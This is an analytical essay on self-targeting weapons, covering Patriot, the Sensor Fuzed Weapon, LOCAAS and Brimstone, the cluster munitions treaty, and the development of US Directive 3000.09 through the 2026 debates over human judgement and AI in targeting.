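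Training ran until the summer of 2006, and Hawley's laboratory then took part in the test of the software and the new team. The test crews had completed their training events without reaching the required standard. During the test, fratricides and the conditions that lead to them were still "all-too-frequent". Organisers rewrote parts of the test to work around what crews could not do. Hawley's team then came under heavy pressure to support a conditional release of the software, on the promise that someone would fix the problems later.

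Part of the reason was administrative. When a test exposes an equipment fault, the Army requires the responsible manager to produce a repair plan. The evaluators believed they had no authority to demand such a plan from the commands that run training. So, unlike a fault in the radar, a crew's inability to tell when the computer was wrong was no one's responsibility to fix and had no deadline.

By 2017, according to Hawley, training courses were still not much longer, crews still left the job too soon, and operators in tests of new software still made mistakes like those of 2003, especially when events did not follow the script. The Air Force still had to approve every Patriot shot. American policy also required "positive human control" over such systems, but nobody had clearly defined the term. In his experience, officials considered the requirement met if a person was sitting at the console.

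## Anti-armour weapons: one accepted, one cancelled, one restricted

Patriot's computer misclassified a descending jet as a missile. Building a weapon to find tanks is harder, because tanks share the ground with lorries, buses and tractors, and a simple sensor detects them all as warm pieces of metal of roughly the same size.

NATO planners could mostly ignore this during the Cold War. They expected to fight tens of thousands of massed Soviet armoured vehicles. According to Defense Media Network's *Dual-Mode Brimstone Missile Proves Itself in Combat*, they wanted weapons that could destroy hundreds of them an hour. Aircrews couldn't aim at that many vehicles one by one, so engineers designed weapons that would find vehicles by themselves. The US Air Force bought and used one of these, the Sensor Fuzed Weapon. The Royal Air Force bought another, Brimstone, but then found it couldn't use the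 missile as intended. LOCAAS, which American engineers developed after the 1991 Gulf War to find missile launchers, worked in tests but never entered service.

### How a skeet picks a vehicle

The Sensor Fuzed Weapon is a cluster bomb, a casing that opens in the air and scatters smaller munitions. The basic version is the CBU-97, and the CBU-105 adds a tail kit that corrects for wind. Both versions carry 40 "skeets", which are shaped like hockey pucks, measure 13 centimetres across and weigh 3.6 kilograms each.

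Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Devastating Impact of Sensor Fuzed Weapons* (1998) describes a typical low-level attack. An aircraft drops the bomb from about 300 feet, and the casing opens a second later. Ten canisters come out and hang on parachutes for about eight seconds. Each then throws out four spinning skeets at about 100 feet. An infrared sensor on each skeet scans the ground for something hot, and in later versions a laser also measures the object's height. If the readings match a vehicle, the skeet detonates and fires a slug of metal down into it. If they don't, the skeet explodes at a preset time, according to the magazine's *CBU-105 SFW*.

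The target profile is therefore something like "hot, and about as tall as a vehicle". That covers a tank, and probably also a lorry that has just been driven. The Air Force listed support vehicles among the targets, so it didn't regard this as a flaw. One planned upgrade added a ring of metal shards around the slug to make the skeet more effective against vehicles without armour.

One bomb covers about 500 by 1,200 feet, or 5.6 hectares. The improved version was meant to cover about 10 hectares. A B-1B bomber can carry 30 of the bombs, so a single aircraft can release 1,200 skeets.

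The crew chooses the patch of ground and the moment, and a few seconds later each skeet selects an individual vehicle. Work explains that the Pentagon still counts the weapon as semi-autonomous, because a person has picked the group of vehicles. That is reasonable for an attack on a tank column, because if every vehicle in the patch is an enemy tank, it hardly matters which skeet hits which one. But the person who picked the group may not be in the aircraft. In one of the three targeting methods the magazine describes, an outside sensor gives the weapon its destination and the pilot never sees the target.

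### Iraq and Yemen

On 2 April 2003, B-52 crews dropped six CBU-105s on a column of Iraqi tanks heading south out of Baghdad. Burnham, in *B-52 crews use 'smart-guided' cluster bomb*, reports that this was the weapon's first use in combat and that it destroyed the tanks. The attack was very close to the battle the designers had planned for. Human Rights Watch lists 88 CBU-105s among the 1,276 cluster bombs that American and British aircraft dropped in Iraq that year. Those 88 carried 3,520 skeets, out of nearly 248,000 submunitions in all.

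The next known use was in Yemen, where a Saudi-led coalition began bombing in March 2015. Human Rights Watch (2016) documented at least six air strikes there with CBU-105s. A strike near the village of al-Amar in April 2015 wounded two or three people. Medical staff told Human Rights Watch that at least two of them were civilians, while a witness said that one of the wounded was a fighter. Another strike, on the port of Hodaida in December 2015, injured a woman and two children in their homes.

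In at least three of the attacks, investigators found canisters with skeets still attached. Photographs from a quarry at Amran, which aircraft bombed in February 2016, show eight unreleased skeets in three canisters. US export rules allow a failure rate of no more than 1 percent. At that rate, one would expect eight failures from about 800 skeets, which is the number in 20 bombs. An F-15E carries 12 of these bombs, according to the magazine, and a witness at Amran described one aircraft.

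The eight skeets at the quarry were in three canisters and may reflect only three separate faults, so they can't be used to estimate a reliable failure rate. The export rule also counts only munitions that fail "after arming", and a skeet that never left its canister may not have armed. Human Rights Watch helps lead the campaign against cluster bombs and was looking for failures. Still, it found them in half of the documented strikes, which is hard to reconcile with the reliability that the US government and the manufacturer, Textron, had claimed.

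The duds were mechanical failures, and better target recognition would not have prevented them. Public evidence does not establish what hurt the people in Hodaida and al-Amar. A skeet may have identified a car as a target, or may have found no target and exploded on its timer above a house. But investigators found no armoured vehicles at any of the sites. At Amran the nearest military base was more than two kilometres away, though factory staff said Houthi fighters had occupied two or three huts on the quarry road.

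So a weapon designed for tank columns had been dropped over places with no known tanks. US law barred buyers from using it where civilians normally live. A Textron spokesman answered that the skeets are "not intended to target human beings at all" and that the company was not in the plane dropping the bomb. Both statements are true, but the weapon had been safe in Iraq because of what was on the ground beneath it, and neither the skeet's sensors nor the sales contract could guarantee the same conditions elsewhere.

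### A treaty that requires self-targeting

When 107 governments met in Dublin in May 2008 to negotiate a ban on cluster munitions, nobody had the evidence from Yemen yet. The governments were mainly concerned about bomblets without sensors. An ordinary American cluster bomb of the kind used in Iraq scatters 202 of these bomblets, which either explode where they land or lie unexploded until someone touches them.

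The *Convention on Cluster Munitions* bans cluster munitions, but Article 2(2)(c) excludes from the definition any munition that meets all five of its conditions. The table compares the Sensor Fuzed Weapon with each condition.

| Condition | Sensor Fuzed Weapon |
| --- | --- |
| Fewer than ten explosive submunitions | Fails: ten canisters, 40 skeets |
| Each weighs more than four kilograms | Fails: a skeet weighs 3.6 kilograms |
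| Each is designed to "detect and engage a single target object" | Passes |
| Each has an electronic self-destruction mechanism | Passes |
| Each has an electronic self-deactivating feature | Passes |

The treaty bans the Sensor Fuzed Weapon because its submunitions are too many and too light. It does not ban the French-Swedish artillery shell BONUS or the German SMArt 155. *Unacceptable Harm* (Borrie, 2009), a history of the negotiations, explains that each of these shells falls outside the definition because it releases only two sensor-fuzed submunitions, both with self-destruct features.

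The third condition legally requires any explosive submunition that a treaty member fires at ground targets to find its own target. The treaty bans unguided bomblets even if they are made more reliable, as Britain's M-85 was with a self-destruct fuze. Some states also copied the condition into national law. A bill in the Parliament of Canada, for example, exempts submunitions designed to "detect and engage a target that is a single object".

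The drafters had a humanitarian argument for this. The conference's *Summary Record of Eleventh Session of the Committee of the Whole* (2008) covers a long debate about the clause. Germany said most plainly that the aim was to ban munitions that attack an area and allow those that attack a point. Britain cited the ICRC president's view that cluster munitions had three main problems: they were inaccurate, unreliable, and used in massive numbers. A sensor deals with the first problem, the two electronic features with the second, and the limit of nine with the third. The ICRC supported the minimum weight because it would stop states from getting around the limit on numbers. Australia warned that too broad a ban might lead states to develop weapons that did more harm to civilians.

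Borrie, who attended the talks, writes that many delegates recognised most of the proposed exemptions as attempts by states to keep weapons they already owned. France, Sweden and Germany, whose companies made BONUS and SMArt 155, all supported technical criteria. France also wanted a weight criterion to exempt a runway-attack weapon.

More than 40 governments spoke about the definition in that session, and many wanted no exemption at all. Jamaica doubted that any cluster munition caused "acceptable" harm. Argentina, Spain and Venezuela complained that the clause favoured certain technologies. Laos, which still has bomblets from the Vietnam War in its fields, wanted specific evidence that the exempted weapons were safe. In the summary record, nobody objected that a sensor, rather than a person, would pick the vehicle. Spain came closest when it asked for a definition of the "pre-defined area"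 in which a submunition could attack, to keep it from hitting non-military targets.

The chair's method may have contributed to this. Don MacKay, the New Zealand ambassador who ran the talks on the definition, planned to test each side by asking about known harm. He would ask opponents of an exemption, "Can you point to problems that have arisen from this weapon?" That was an effective way to expose weak arguments for unguided bomblets, which had a long record of killing civilians. But the Sensor Fuzed Weapon's only known combat use by then was in Iraq five years earlier, so opponents had almost no record to cite.

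Campaigners against cluster bombs were also divided. Their slogan demanded a ban with no exceptions, and some were angry that their own negotiators had helped to shape an exception. The negotiators thought that refusing to discuss exceptions would reduce their influence and lead to worse ones. Borrie records that Richard Moyes, who led for the campaign on definitions, argued that cluster munitions are distinctive because they spread explosive force over an area, which a shell with two sensors doesn't do.

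The drafters were probably right about the harm they were trying to prevent. Two submunitions that each look for a vehicle should endanger fewer farmers than 202 bomblets that don't. The drafters had no reason to treat the sensor's selection of a vehicle as a separate danger, because the humanitarian problem they were addressing came from weapons that didn't select targets.

The United States never joined the treaty. It stopped buying cluster munitions in 2007 but keeps its existing ones for a possible war in Korea, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. To avoid leaving duds that could explode later, the Air Force is gradually replacing its older area weapons with bombs that scatter metal fragments instead of explosive submunitions, though the fragments can't distinguish a tank from a bus.

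### LOCAAS and the 62-square-mile box

During the 1991 Gulf War, Iraqi crews fired ballistic missiles from mobile launchers, then drove off to hide. The Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System, or LOCAAS, was meant to find such launchers. It was a miniature aircraft with a warhead and a laser radar, which measures the shape of objects on the ground. Work writes that it could fly 70 miles, search 62 square miles, and destroy any object that matched its library of approved targets. If the search area was closer, it had enough fuel to search more ground.

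That box is about 2,900 times as large as the area a basic Sensor Fuzed Weapon covers. A crew dropping that weapon has usually learned shortly beforehand that there are tanks in the area it covers, while a crew releasing LOCAAS would know only that a launcher might be somewhere in an area larger than many cities.

The formulas that Kish and colleagues derived for this type of munition show the effect of such a large area. The table below uses their sensor at its best fixed setting and assumes one launcher in the box. It varies only the number of other objects the sensor could mistake for a launcher.

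| Similar objects | Expected in the box | Hits the launcher | Hits something else | Attacks nothing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One per 100 square miles | 0.6 | 72% | 1% | 27% |
| One per 10 square miles | 6.2 | 67% | 9% | 24% |
| One per square mile | 62 | 36% | 58% | 6% |

The sensor is hypothetical, and LOCAAS may have had a better one. Planners could also make it stricter in busy areas, though it would then miss more launchers. But the same munition that almost never hits the wrong vehicle in an empty desert usually does so when there is one petrol tanker or long lorry per square mile, which is not heavy traffic.

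Work's explanation of why LOCAAS never entered service fits this. He writes that Pentagon leaders thought the risk of unintended engagements was too high, especially as the search area grew or the mission got longer. A radio link to an operator could have solved the problem, but it would have made the weapon more expensive and given enemies something to jam or attack.

Lockheed Martin tested the link on 21 October 2005, when an operator controlled a LOCAAS over a test range in Florida and redirected it in flight (AeroSpace News, *Lockheed Martin Tests LOCAAS*, 2005). *Powered low cost autonomous attack system* (Savage, O'Neal and Brown, 2006) describes an Air Force programme that used a commercial satellite link for the same purpose. One operator could watch and direct several munitions at once, and could also use them as scouts. The Pentagon did not field the weapon, even though it had a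 way to put a person back in charge that worked at least in tests.

This makes it hard to treat LOCAAS as a case of restraint alone. If the risk of hitting the wrong vehicle had been the only obstacle, the version with an operator should have gone ahead. Cost and vulnerability must have mattered too, and perhaps the Air Force wanted other things more. Work gives no figures for the cost of the link.

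His account has another weakness. He supports it by quoting a 2012 Pentagon directive, which requires a weapon to finish its attack within the time its commander intended or else stop and ask. But Savage and colleagues had reported their tests six years earlier. If officials dropped LOCAAS soon after those tests, the directive can't have been the rule that stopped it, though it may well express a worry they already had.

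LOCAAS is the only weapon Work names as proof that the US military will give up a promising weapon it considers too risky. He also mentions an Army missile that was to carry six target-seeking anti-armour submunitions up to 190 miles, but he doesn't say why it never reached the troops. Armed forces abandon many projects for ordinary reasons, and the public record on LOCAAS is too thin to show how much the fear of unintended engagements influenced the decision. Still, the Pentagon held LOCAAS back before anyone had used it, which it had not done with TASM.

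### Brimstone and the school bus

Brimstone is a British missile about as long as a tall man, and one Tornado jet could carry 18 of them. CSIS records that the RAF asked for such a missile in 1982. The government chose a design in 1988, cancelled it in 1990 and restarted it in 1992. The missile was meant for the Cold War but entered service on 31 March 2005, about fifteen years after that war ended.

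The original Brimstone missile found vehicles with a radar of very short wavelength, which gives a fairly detailed picture of an object and works through smoke, fog and rain. A pilot could designate a target before firing, or the crew could program a "kill box", fire from beyond sight of it, and leave the missile to search the box for vehicles. Lake writes in *Brimstone proves a sure-fire success* that the software could also prioritise some kinds of target.

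By 2005 the RAF had finally received Brimstone, but British forces were fighting insurgents in Iraq, and would soon be fighting them across southern Afghanistan, rather than columns of tanks. Defense Media Network gives the example of a school bus full of children and a pickup truck full of fighters, which look much the same to the missile's radar. The rules of engagement required a person to watch the target until the moment of impact, so the RAF couldn't use a missile that found its own targets.

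In 2007 it issued an urgent request for a version that kept a person involved. The manufacturer, MBDA, fitted a small laser-spot seeker into the nose beside the radar and changed the software. FlightGlobal (2008) reported that the head of the RAF confirmed the work in June 2008. The new version, Dual Mode Brimstone, entered service that December, and crews first fired it in combat in Afghanistan in June 2009.

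The person holding the laser on the vehicle can check what it is and, in principle, steer the missile away at the last moment by moving the beam. However, the missile has kept its radar, and MBDA (2023) still offers it with three modes.

| Mode | Intended use | What picks the vehicle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Laser | Targets that stand still and return little or no radar echo | The person with the laser |
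| Laser and radar | Fast vehicles in cluttered surroundings | The person with the laser, after which the radar can follow the vehicle |
| Radar, fire-and-forget | Several targets at once | The missile's software, if the crew has given it only an area |

The change made Brimstone more useful as well as more controllable, much as the camera had done for Harop. Crews in Afghanistan could hit moving motorcycles, a target that planners preparing for war on the North German plain had not considered. During the 2011 war in Libya, RAF crews destroyed tanks sheltering in a narrow alley without damaging the buildings around them. Adding a person did little to reduce the missile's effectiveness, and it let the RAF fire the missile in many more places. That made restraint easy to accept, so Brimstone is weak evidence of whether the RAF would have kept a person involved if doing so had meant losing a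 battle.

Cost also favoured the converted missile, because the RAF could reuse missiles it had already paid for. Lake notes that the RAF had large stocks of the original left over, and CSIS puts the number converted at 300.

### Radar only, near Sebha

The RAF went back to the radar mode on 15 September 2011. NATO had found a large group of Libyan government armoured vehicles near Sebha, in the southern desert, after reports that troops there were shelling civilians. Two Tornados fired 24 of the original, radar-only missiles in groups of six, 12 and six. The Ministry of Defence's *RAF conducts precision strikes over Libya* (2011) describes this as the first time crews had fired Brimstones in a salvo in combat, with the radar guiding each missile to a separate vehicle.

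Observers saw seven or eight vehicles on fire. The ministry thought others were probably destroyed or badly damaged, and there were no reports of harm to civilians. This is much weaker evidence of success than the figure usually quoted for Brimstone in Libya, a 98 percent success rate from more than 120 missiles, which would mean that only two or three failed in the whole campaign. If that figure includes the salvo, either most of the 24 missiles hit something without causing a visible fire, or several hit the same vehicles. It seems more likely that the figure leaves out the salvo and covers missiles that a person guided, since it generally appears in praise of the dual-mode version.

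A hit rate also measures only whether the missile reached its target, not whether the target was the right one. The crew had already made that judgement for the laser shots, but nobody has published which targets the 24 missiles in the salvo selected.

The mode came back into use because the conditions it was designed for had returned, with many armoured vehicles together in a desert and few other vehicles expected nearby. Supply may also have played a part. CSIS reports that at one point in the campaign the RAF had fewer than ten dual-mode missiles left, and it still had plenty of the old ones.

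Britain promised Ukraine "hundreds" of Brimstones in 2022, and UK Defence Journal reproduces what was probably the first footage of them in use, from 17 May 2022. It shows two vehicles, which the Ukrainians identified as tanks, being hit in quick succession, reportedly deep behind the front line. The Armourer's Bench, a site about military equipment, suggests that the video may show missiles flying in parallel as a salvo. This is plausible, because Ukrainian crews fired from converted trucks at long range and could not have seen the vehicles. But a drone or a soldier nearer the target could have held a laser on each one. In November 2022 Britain also sent the longer-ranged Brimstone 2, which The Kyiv Independent's *Britain sends Ukraine advanced Brimstone missiles* (2022) calls laser-guided, though it also has a radar seeker. No public source confirms which mode the crews used.

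If Ukrainian crews did use the radar alone, they needed no new weapon or software, because the British restriction was in the rules of engagement and Britain delivered the missile with its original abilities intact. According to Janes, the current Brimstone 3A keeps both sensors.

### Price, area and traffic

Price explains little about which weapon survived. A Sensor Fuzed Weapon cost $360,000 at first and about $260,000 in full production, or $6,500 for each skeet. The US Air Force still bought it, although it cut its planned purchase from almost 17,000 to 5,000, probably more because Soviet tanks had disappeared than because of the price. LOCAAS was meant to be cheap but never entered service. Cost mainly affected how each force could fix the problem. The RAF could convert missiles it had in storage, while the Pentagon would have had to pay for a data link on a weapon whose main attraction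 was its low price.

The size of the search area is a better explanation. The Sensor Fuzed Weapon covers a few hectares within half a minute of release, and the United States accepted it. LOCAAS would have searched thousands of times as much ground, and its critics inside the Pentagon worried about the size of that area. But search area can't explain the restriction on Brimstone, because the RAF withheld the missile's radar-only mode in Afghanistan and used it in Libya, although the missile and its range were the same.

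The difference between those two wars was the number of civilian vehicles a crew could expect near the target. This explanation also fits the other two weapons. At one civilian vehicle per square mile, fewer than one in 40 of the patches that a basic Sensor Fuzed Weapon covers would contain a civilian vehicle, while a LOCAAS box would contain about 62. The deciding factor seems to have been how many wrong vehicles the weapon was likely to meet, which depends on both the area and the traffic. Commanders can reduce that number by shrinking the box, attacking in a desert, or having a person mark the target.

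Three weapons are too few to prove this pattern, which fits American and British choices better than Saudi ones. The Saudi-led coalition in Yemen used the Sensor Fuzed Weapon in and near populated areas. A British crew in Afghanistan could not have fired a radar-only Brimstone in such places. The Americans had accepted the Sensor Fuzed Weapon for use against tank columns, but once the coalition had bought it, coalition aircrews decided where to release it.

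## The US directive on autonomy in weapons, 2012 to 2026

Until 2012, American officials decided case by case on weapons that find their own targets, such as TASM, the Sensor Fuzed Weapon and LOCAAS. In November of that year, the Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, which set one policy for all such weapons. Paul Scharre led the group that drafted it, and Michael Horowitz, who has written with Scharre, later ran the Pentagon office that revised it.

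A team designing a self-targeting munition had good reason to want a written policy, because senior officials could reject a munition that had passed its tests if they feared it would hit the wrong thing. This seems to have happened, at least in part, with LOCAAS. The 2012 directive gave designers only some of the guidance they needed. *NOTEWORTHY* (Scharre, 2023), a commentary on the revised version, says the original outlined a review but left it unclear how to start one or whom to ask whether a weapon needed one.

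### The 2012 rules

The directive's central requirement is that a weapon's design must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate". According to Just Security, US diplomats told the UN in 2016 that the government had left the term vague on purpose, because the right level depends on where the weapon operates. This flexibility is reasonable, since a torpedo in the deep ocean needs less supervision than a missile in a shipping lane, but it makes it very hard to show that a particular weapon fails the requirement.

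The directive also requires a weapon to finish its attack within the time its commander intended, or else to stop or request an operator's input before continuing. Trained operators must be able to understand its controls, and testers must retest the safety features after every software change.

Some weapons also need a senior review, in which three officials must approve the weapon before formal development and again before the armed forces field it. The officials are the under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's highest-ranking officer. The deputy secretary of defense can waive most of the review requirements when there is an urgent military need.

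Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the review. So are weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against attacks too fast or too numerous for a crew to handle, if a person supervises them and they do not select people as targets. The only other exemption is for weapons that use non-lethal, non-physical force, such as some kinds of jamming. The directive does not apply at all to mines, cyber weapons or munitions that an operator steers by hand.

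The table applies these rules to older American weapons. Work reports that the Pentagon itself categorized the Sensor Fuzed Weapon. The other categories follow from the directive's wording.

| Weapon | Category in 2012 | Senior review |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fido, dropped on a U-boat that has just dived | Semi-autonomous | No |
| CAPTOR | Mine, outside the directive | No |
| HARM, fired at a radar the crew has detected | Semi-autonomous | No |
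| Patriot in automatic mode | Supervised defence | No |
| Sensor Fuzed Weapon, dropped on a tank column | Semi-autonomous | No |
| LOCAAS, searching 62 square miles with no data link | Autonomous | Yes |

Of the six weapons, only the one that US forces never fielded would have needed the review. The drafters seem to have written the exemptions to fit what the armed forces already had. CAPTOR's exemption is the oddest, because the mine selected a submarine without anyone knowing it was there.

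Patriot is also exempt when it fires at crewed aircraft, because a weapon that selects aircraft counts as targeting equipment, not the people inside. The automatic mode that, in Hawley's account, led to Lieutenant White's death would therefore have needed no senior review.

### One missile in two categories

The directive defines semi-autonomous weapons by whether an operator has selected their targets, but it explicitly includes homing munitions that lock on after launch. These munitions qualify if crews use tactics and procedures to "maximize the probability" that only the selected targets will be in the seeker's view when it switches on.

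The category therefore depends on what the crew intends and how it plans the shot. The Navy retired TASM long before the directive, but the missile is a useful test case because a simulation gives figures for what it would have hit.

| What the crew wants TASM to hit | 2012 text | 2023 text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One cruiser, alone in the search area | Semi-autonomous | Semi-autonomous |
| Any ship in a flotilla the crew has located | Semi-autonomous | Semi-autonomous |
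| One cruiser with neutral ships nearby | Semi-autonomous, if the crew plans the shot to avoid them | The same |
| Any cruiser of one class, anywhere in the search area | Unclear | Autonomous |

The missile, its software and its flight path could be identical in all four rows.

"Maximize" also sets no minimum. A crew meets the condition by doing everything it can to keep other ships out of the seeker's view, even if the missile will probably still hit the wrong one. Based on the simulation, a missile fired at one particular cruiser would have failed about seven times in eight, yet counted as semi-autonomous. If the crew had been willing to hit any enemy warship in the area, the missile would have worked half the time but counted as autonomous, even though the danger to neutral ships would have been the same.

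The directive requires both crews to take appropriate care and follow the law of war and their rules of engagement, but those duties already existed. The senior review was new, and only the crew willing to hit any warship would have needed a missile that had gone through it.

Defining the category by intention made sense because nearly every homing weapon can hit something its crew did not choose. Under a definition based on what a seeker can do, every new torpedo and most air-to-air missiles would have needed three senior signatures, and the review might have become a formality.

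Intentions can also go out of date during an attack. A Just Security article describes a hypothetical brigade that sends a drone swarm against a tank formation spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. The operators selected a specific group, but it is unclear whether the drones may now hunt for its members one by one. To do so, the drones would have to work out which tanks in the area belonged to the formation, a judgement no person has made.

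### What changed in 2023

The Department of Defense reissued the directive in January 2023. Horowitz said the aim was to clarify its language, according to Breaking Defense's *DoD’s update to autonomous weapons policy accounts for AI’s ‘dramatic’ future role* (2023). Scharre considers the new definition of "specific target group" the most significant clarification. The term now means a discrete group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, rather than a model of tank. Under the old text, a designer could have argued that a weapon sent to find every tank of one model was semi-autonomous.

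Several other changes made the rules stricter. A weapon must now stay within its commander's intended area as well as the intended time. The directive sets no maximum area, though calculations by Kish and colleagues suggest that its size matters a great deal. A weapon with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes needs a review, as does an approved autonomous weapon if its software, targets or surroundings change substantially. Procurement officials must also record why they consider a weapon exempt, which Scharre compares to adding a box to tick.

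Other changes loosened the rules. Scharre reads the 2012 text as requiring a supervised defensive weapon to be close to people, who could shut it down by hand if it malfunctioned. Now it can be somewhere else and connected by a network. Supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles are exempt too, even if the attack is slow enough for a person to handle. Testing once had to "ensure" that a weapon worked as expected, but now it must provide "sufficient confidence". The senior officials used to request a waiver together, and now any one of them can request it. The waiver clause also no longer says that the legal review can't be waived, though another paragraph still requires the armed services to carry one out.

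One rule deleted from the 2023 text covered armed drones that lose radio contact with their operators. In 2012, such a drone could count as semi-autonomous only if its design kept it from selecting new targets after losing contact. The deletion may have little effect, because a drone designed to select targets after losing contact has an autonomous mode and needs a review anyway. But designers no longer have a plain rule for lost contact, which is when they have the strongest reason to let a drone choose its own targets.

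### No requirement for a human in the loop

*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* (NOTUS, June 2026) quotes a defence official as saying that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". This common belief is wrong in the usual sense of "in the loop", which is that the weapon waits for a person to approve each target. A person who only supervises and can step in is "on the loop".

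CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before the 2023 revision, notes that the phrase "human in the loop" never appears in Pentagon policy. The revised directive doesn't contain it either, but defines autonomous weapons and explains how to get one approved. Lawfare describes the related belief that the directive bans certain weapons as a widespread misperception, both inside and outside the Pentagon.

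The official may have meant only that a person always decides to launch the weapon. But a person also decides to launch a Harpy, which then circles for two hours and selects a radar by itself.

Many governments want a stricter test. The Cove, an Australian army website, reports that 42 states called for "meaningful human control" at the UN talks on autonomous weapons in September 2025, while NATO's principles refer to "appropriate levels of judgment and care". Both phrases are vague, but they could lead to different results. A commander who chooses an area and a time before launching a missile that nobody can recall has exercised judgment, but it is much harder to argue that anyone controls the missile after launch. The UN had hoped for a binding treaty against fully autonomous weapons by 2026. Governments have discussed these weapons there since 2013, and according to Just Security they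 still disagree about how to define them.

### "Any lawful use" and Anthropic

The Trump administration began to revise the rules for military AI in 2026. On 9 January, Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth ordered a policy requiring AI companies to accept any lawful use of their models (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). In February, the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, began disputing several issues, including the use of Claude in fully autonomous weapons.

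The word "lawful" mattered because no US statute bans autonomous weapons. The main restriction specific to them is the directive, which the Pentagon wrote and can change. The Pentagon can also waive the review that the directive requires. A company that objects to such weapons but accepts any lawful use therefore relies on a policy that its customer controls. A limit in the contract would hold even if the policy changed.

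The Pentagon has a reasonable case too. An elected government is accountable for how it fights, and commanders can't plan around software whose supplier may refuse a lawful order. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* similarly argues that the military should own the software that coordinates drones, partly so that a chief executive's decisions can't affect it.

On 25 June, Bloomberg reported that in April the Pentagon had approved a new targeting doctrine that foresees AI systems starting actions while people monitor them. Life.ru, a Russian outlet with state funding, summarized the story under the headline *Пентагон доверит ИИ выбор целей для ударов в будущих войнах* (2026), or "The Pentagon will entrust AI with choosing targets for strikes in future wars". The headline deserves little weight because the summary describes only a more important role for AI in choosing targets.

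Still, a person who monitors has moved from being in the loop to being on it. If "actions" includes attacks, the doctrine's forecast covers supervised autonomy in general, which the directive exempts from senior review only for defence. A doctrine can't approve a weapon, though, so an offensive weapon of this kind would still need that review.

### The order for a new directive

On 5 June, President Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-11, which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and required it to review the directive every year. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes the aims as faster adoption of AI, systems that people can steer and control, and clear accountability. Crowell & Moring, a law firm, notes that the memorandum also requires agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. A supplier that refuses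 some military uses could therefore lose its contracts.

In a letter to Hegseth about the risks of a rapid rewrite, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked what the Pentagon would do to limit the danger if the new text shortened testing or left commanders and operators less able to exercise judgement. Horowitz, who has left the Pentagon, told NOTUS he was less worried because he trusts the military to put reliability first in the weapons it deploys.

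Armed forces want weapons that work, which helps explain why the Pentagon held LOCAAS back. But Horowitz's argument is weaker when a force is in a hurry. The Navy fielded LRASM 1.1 and new AARGM software before it finished testing them, and the Army played down years of test results showing that Patriot misclassified tracks.

The 90 days ended on 3 September. By early December, the Pentagon had apparently not published a new directive, although it had published both earlier versions. It may have finished the text and not released it. The 2023 version is the latest whose contents are publicly known.

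The Pentagon has moved faster on organisation. On 30 September, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring scattered drone programmes under one headquarters. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that officials plan to name a commander by 7 January 2027 and to have the command partly working by 1 October. According to the memo, Hegseth can delegate powers he already has if Congress does not pass the necessary legislation.

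### What Congress proposed

The Senate Armed Services Committee approved its draft of the annual defence bill on 10 June. According to the Arms Control Association, the draft would put "appropriate levels of human judgment" and the senior review into law, so that the Pentagon could no longer drop them by rewriting its own directive. It also lists what a system must provide:

- supervision by human operators
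- a way to intervene or end an attack
- a fail-safe that allows manual control
- monitoring data for the people in charge
- records of the data and logic behind each choice of target

The list is much more concrete than the word "appropriate", and some homing weapons might not meet it. Nobody can intervene in a HARM's flight or take manual control of it. If the final law covered only autonomous weapons, such missiles would be unaffected as long as they counted as semi-autonomous, so the definition would matter even more than it does now.

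The committee also wants a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Such a record would have made the pattern in Patriot's near misses and test errors harder to overlook.

The draft urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons technology, but it would ban letting AI decide to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. NOTUS reports that the draft would also forbid the military to use AI to track constitutionally protected groups or individuals in the United States. The House committee's version, approved on 5 June, mostly tells the Pentagon to consider similar issues when it updates the directive. In the summer of 2026, it was still uncertain whether Congress would pass either draft.

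### Software that proposes targets

The directive applies only to weapons, as its 2023 text makes explicit, but much of the military's new AI is used before anyone fires. According to NOTUS, Claude reportedly helped orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the American campaign against Iran in 2026, or about one every 86 seconds. If a person approved each target, even a homing missile fired at it would count as semi-autonomous under the directive, however little time that person had to decide.

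CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes widening the definition of an autonomous weapon to any agent, including software that commands other weapons, that can select and engage targets without further human intervention. That would cover a program that by itself sends drones to attack. It would not cover the Iran case if people approved the targets, because the software only proposed them.

None of the directive's categories measures the quality of the approval, which is what matters there. Bode's concern about "ornamental" operators applies as much to an officer with a list of a thousand targets as to one watching a drone's video. The quality of an approval also depends on the data behind it. Early in the same war, American forces mistakenly struck a girls' school that was labelled as a military facility, reportedly because the data was out of date.

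### A brake or a green light

Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association told Breaking Defense (2023) that he thought the revised directive was "meant to give a green light to commanders and project managers", since they now knew what criteria they had to satisfy. On this view, the Pentagon made its existing practice official policy, which made it easier to go further. The exemptions support his view because they cover nearly every self-targeting weapon that US forces had already accepted, and the 2023 text widened them. Human Rights Watch (2023) adds that neither version makes clear what an appropriate level of judgement is or who decides.

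Lawfare describes the directive as a layer of scrutiny on top of the usual procurement steps, and CSIS calls the senior review "incredibly rigorous". A munition like LOCAAS now needs approval from three senior officials at two stages, a requirement that did not exist before 2012.

Both readings fit part of the evidence. For homing weapons like those already in service, the directive added little scrutiny and gave an official category to a practice that crews had followed since 1943. That probably made similar new weapons somewhat easier to approve, because the designer of a missile that locks on after launch can now cite a clause that covers it. The directive made approval harder for weapons meant to search an area for any target of a given type.

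It is much less clear whether the review has ever stopped a weapon. In February 2023, more than ten years after the directive appeared, Breaking Defense found it unclear whether any weapon had gone through the review. The requirement may have discouraged designers from proposing autonomous weapons, or the exemptions may have been wide enough that few weapons needed a review. Figures on how many weapons officials have approved, refused or exempted by waiver would help decide between these explanations, but none appear to be public.

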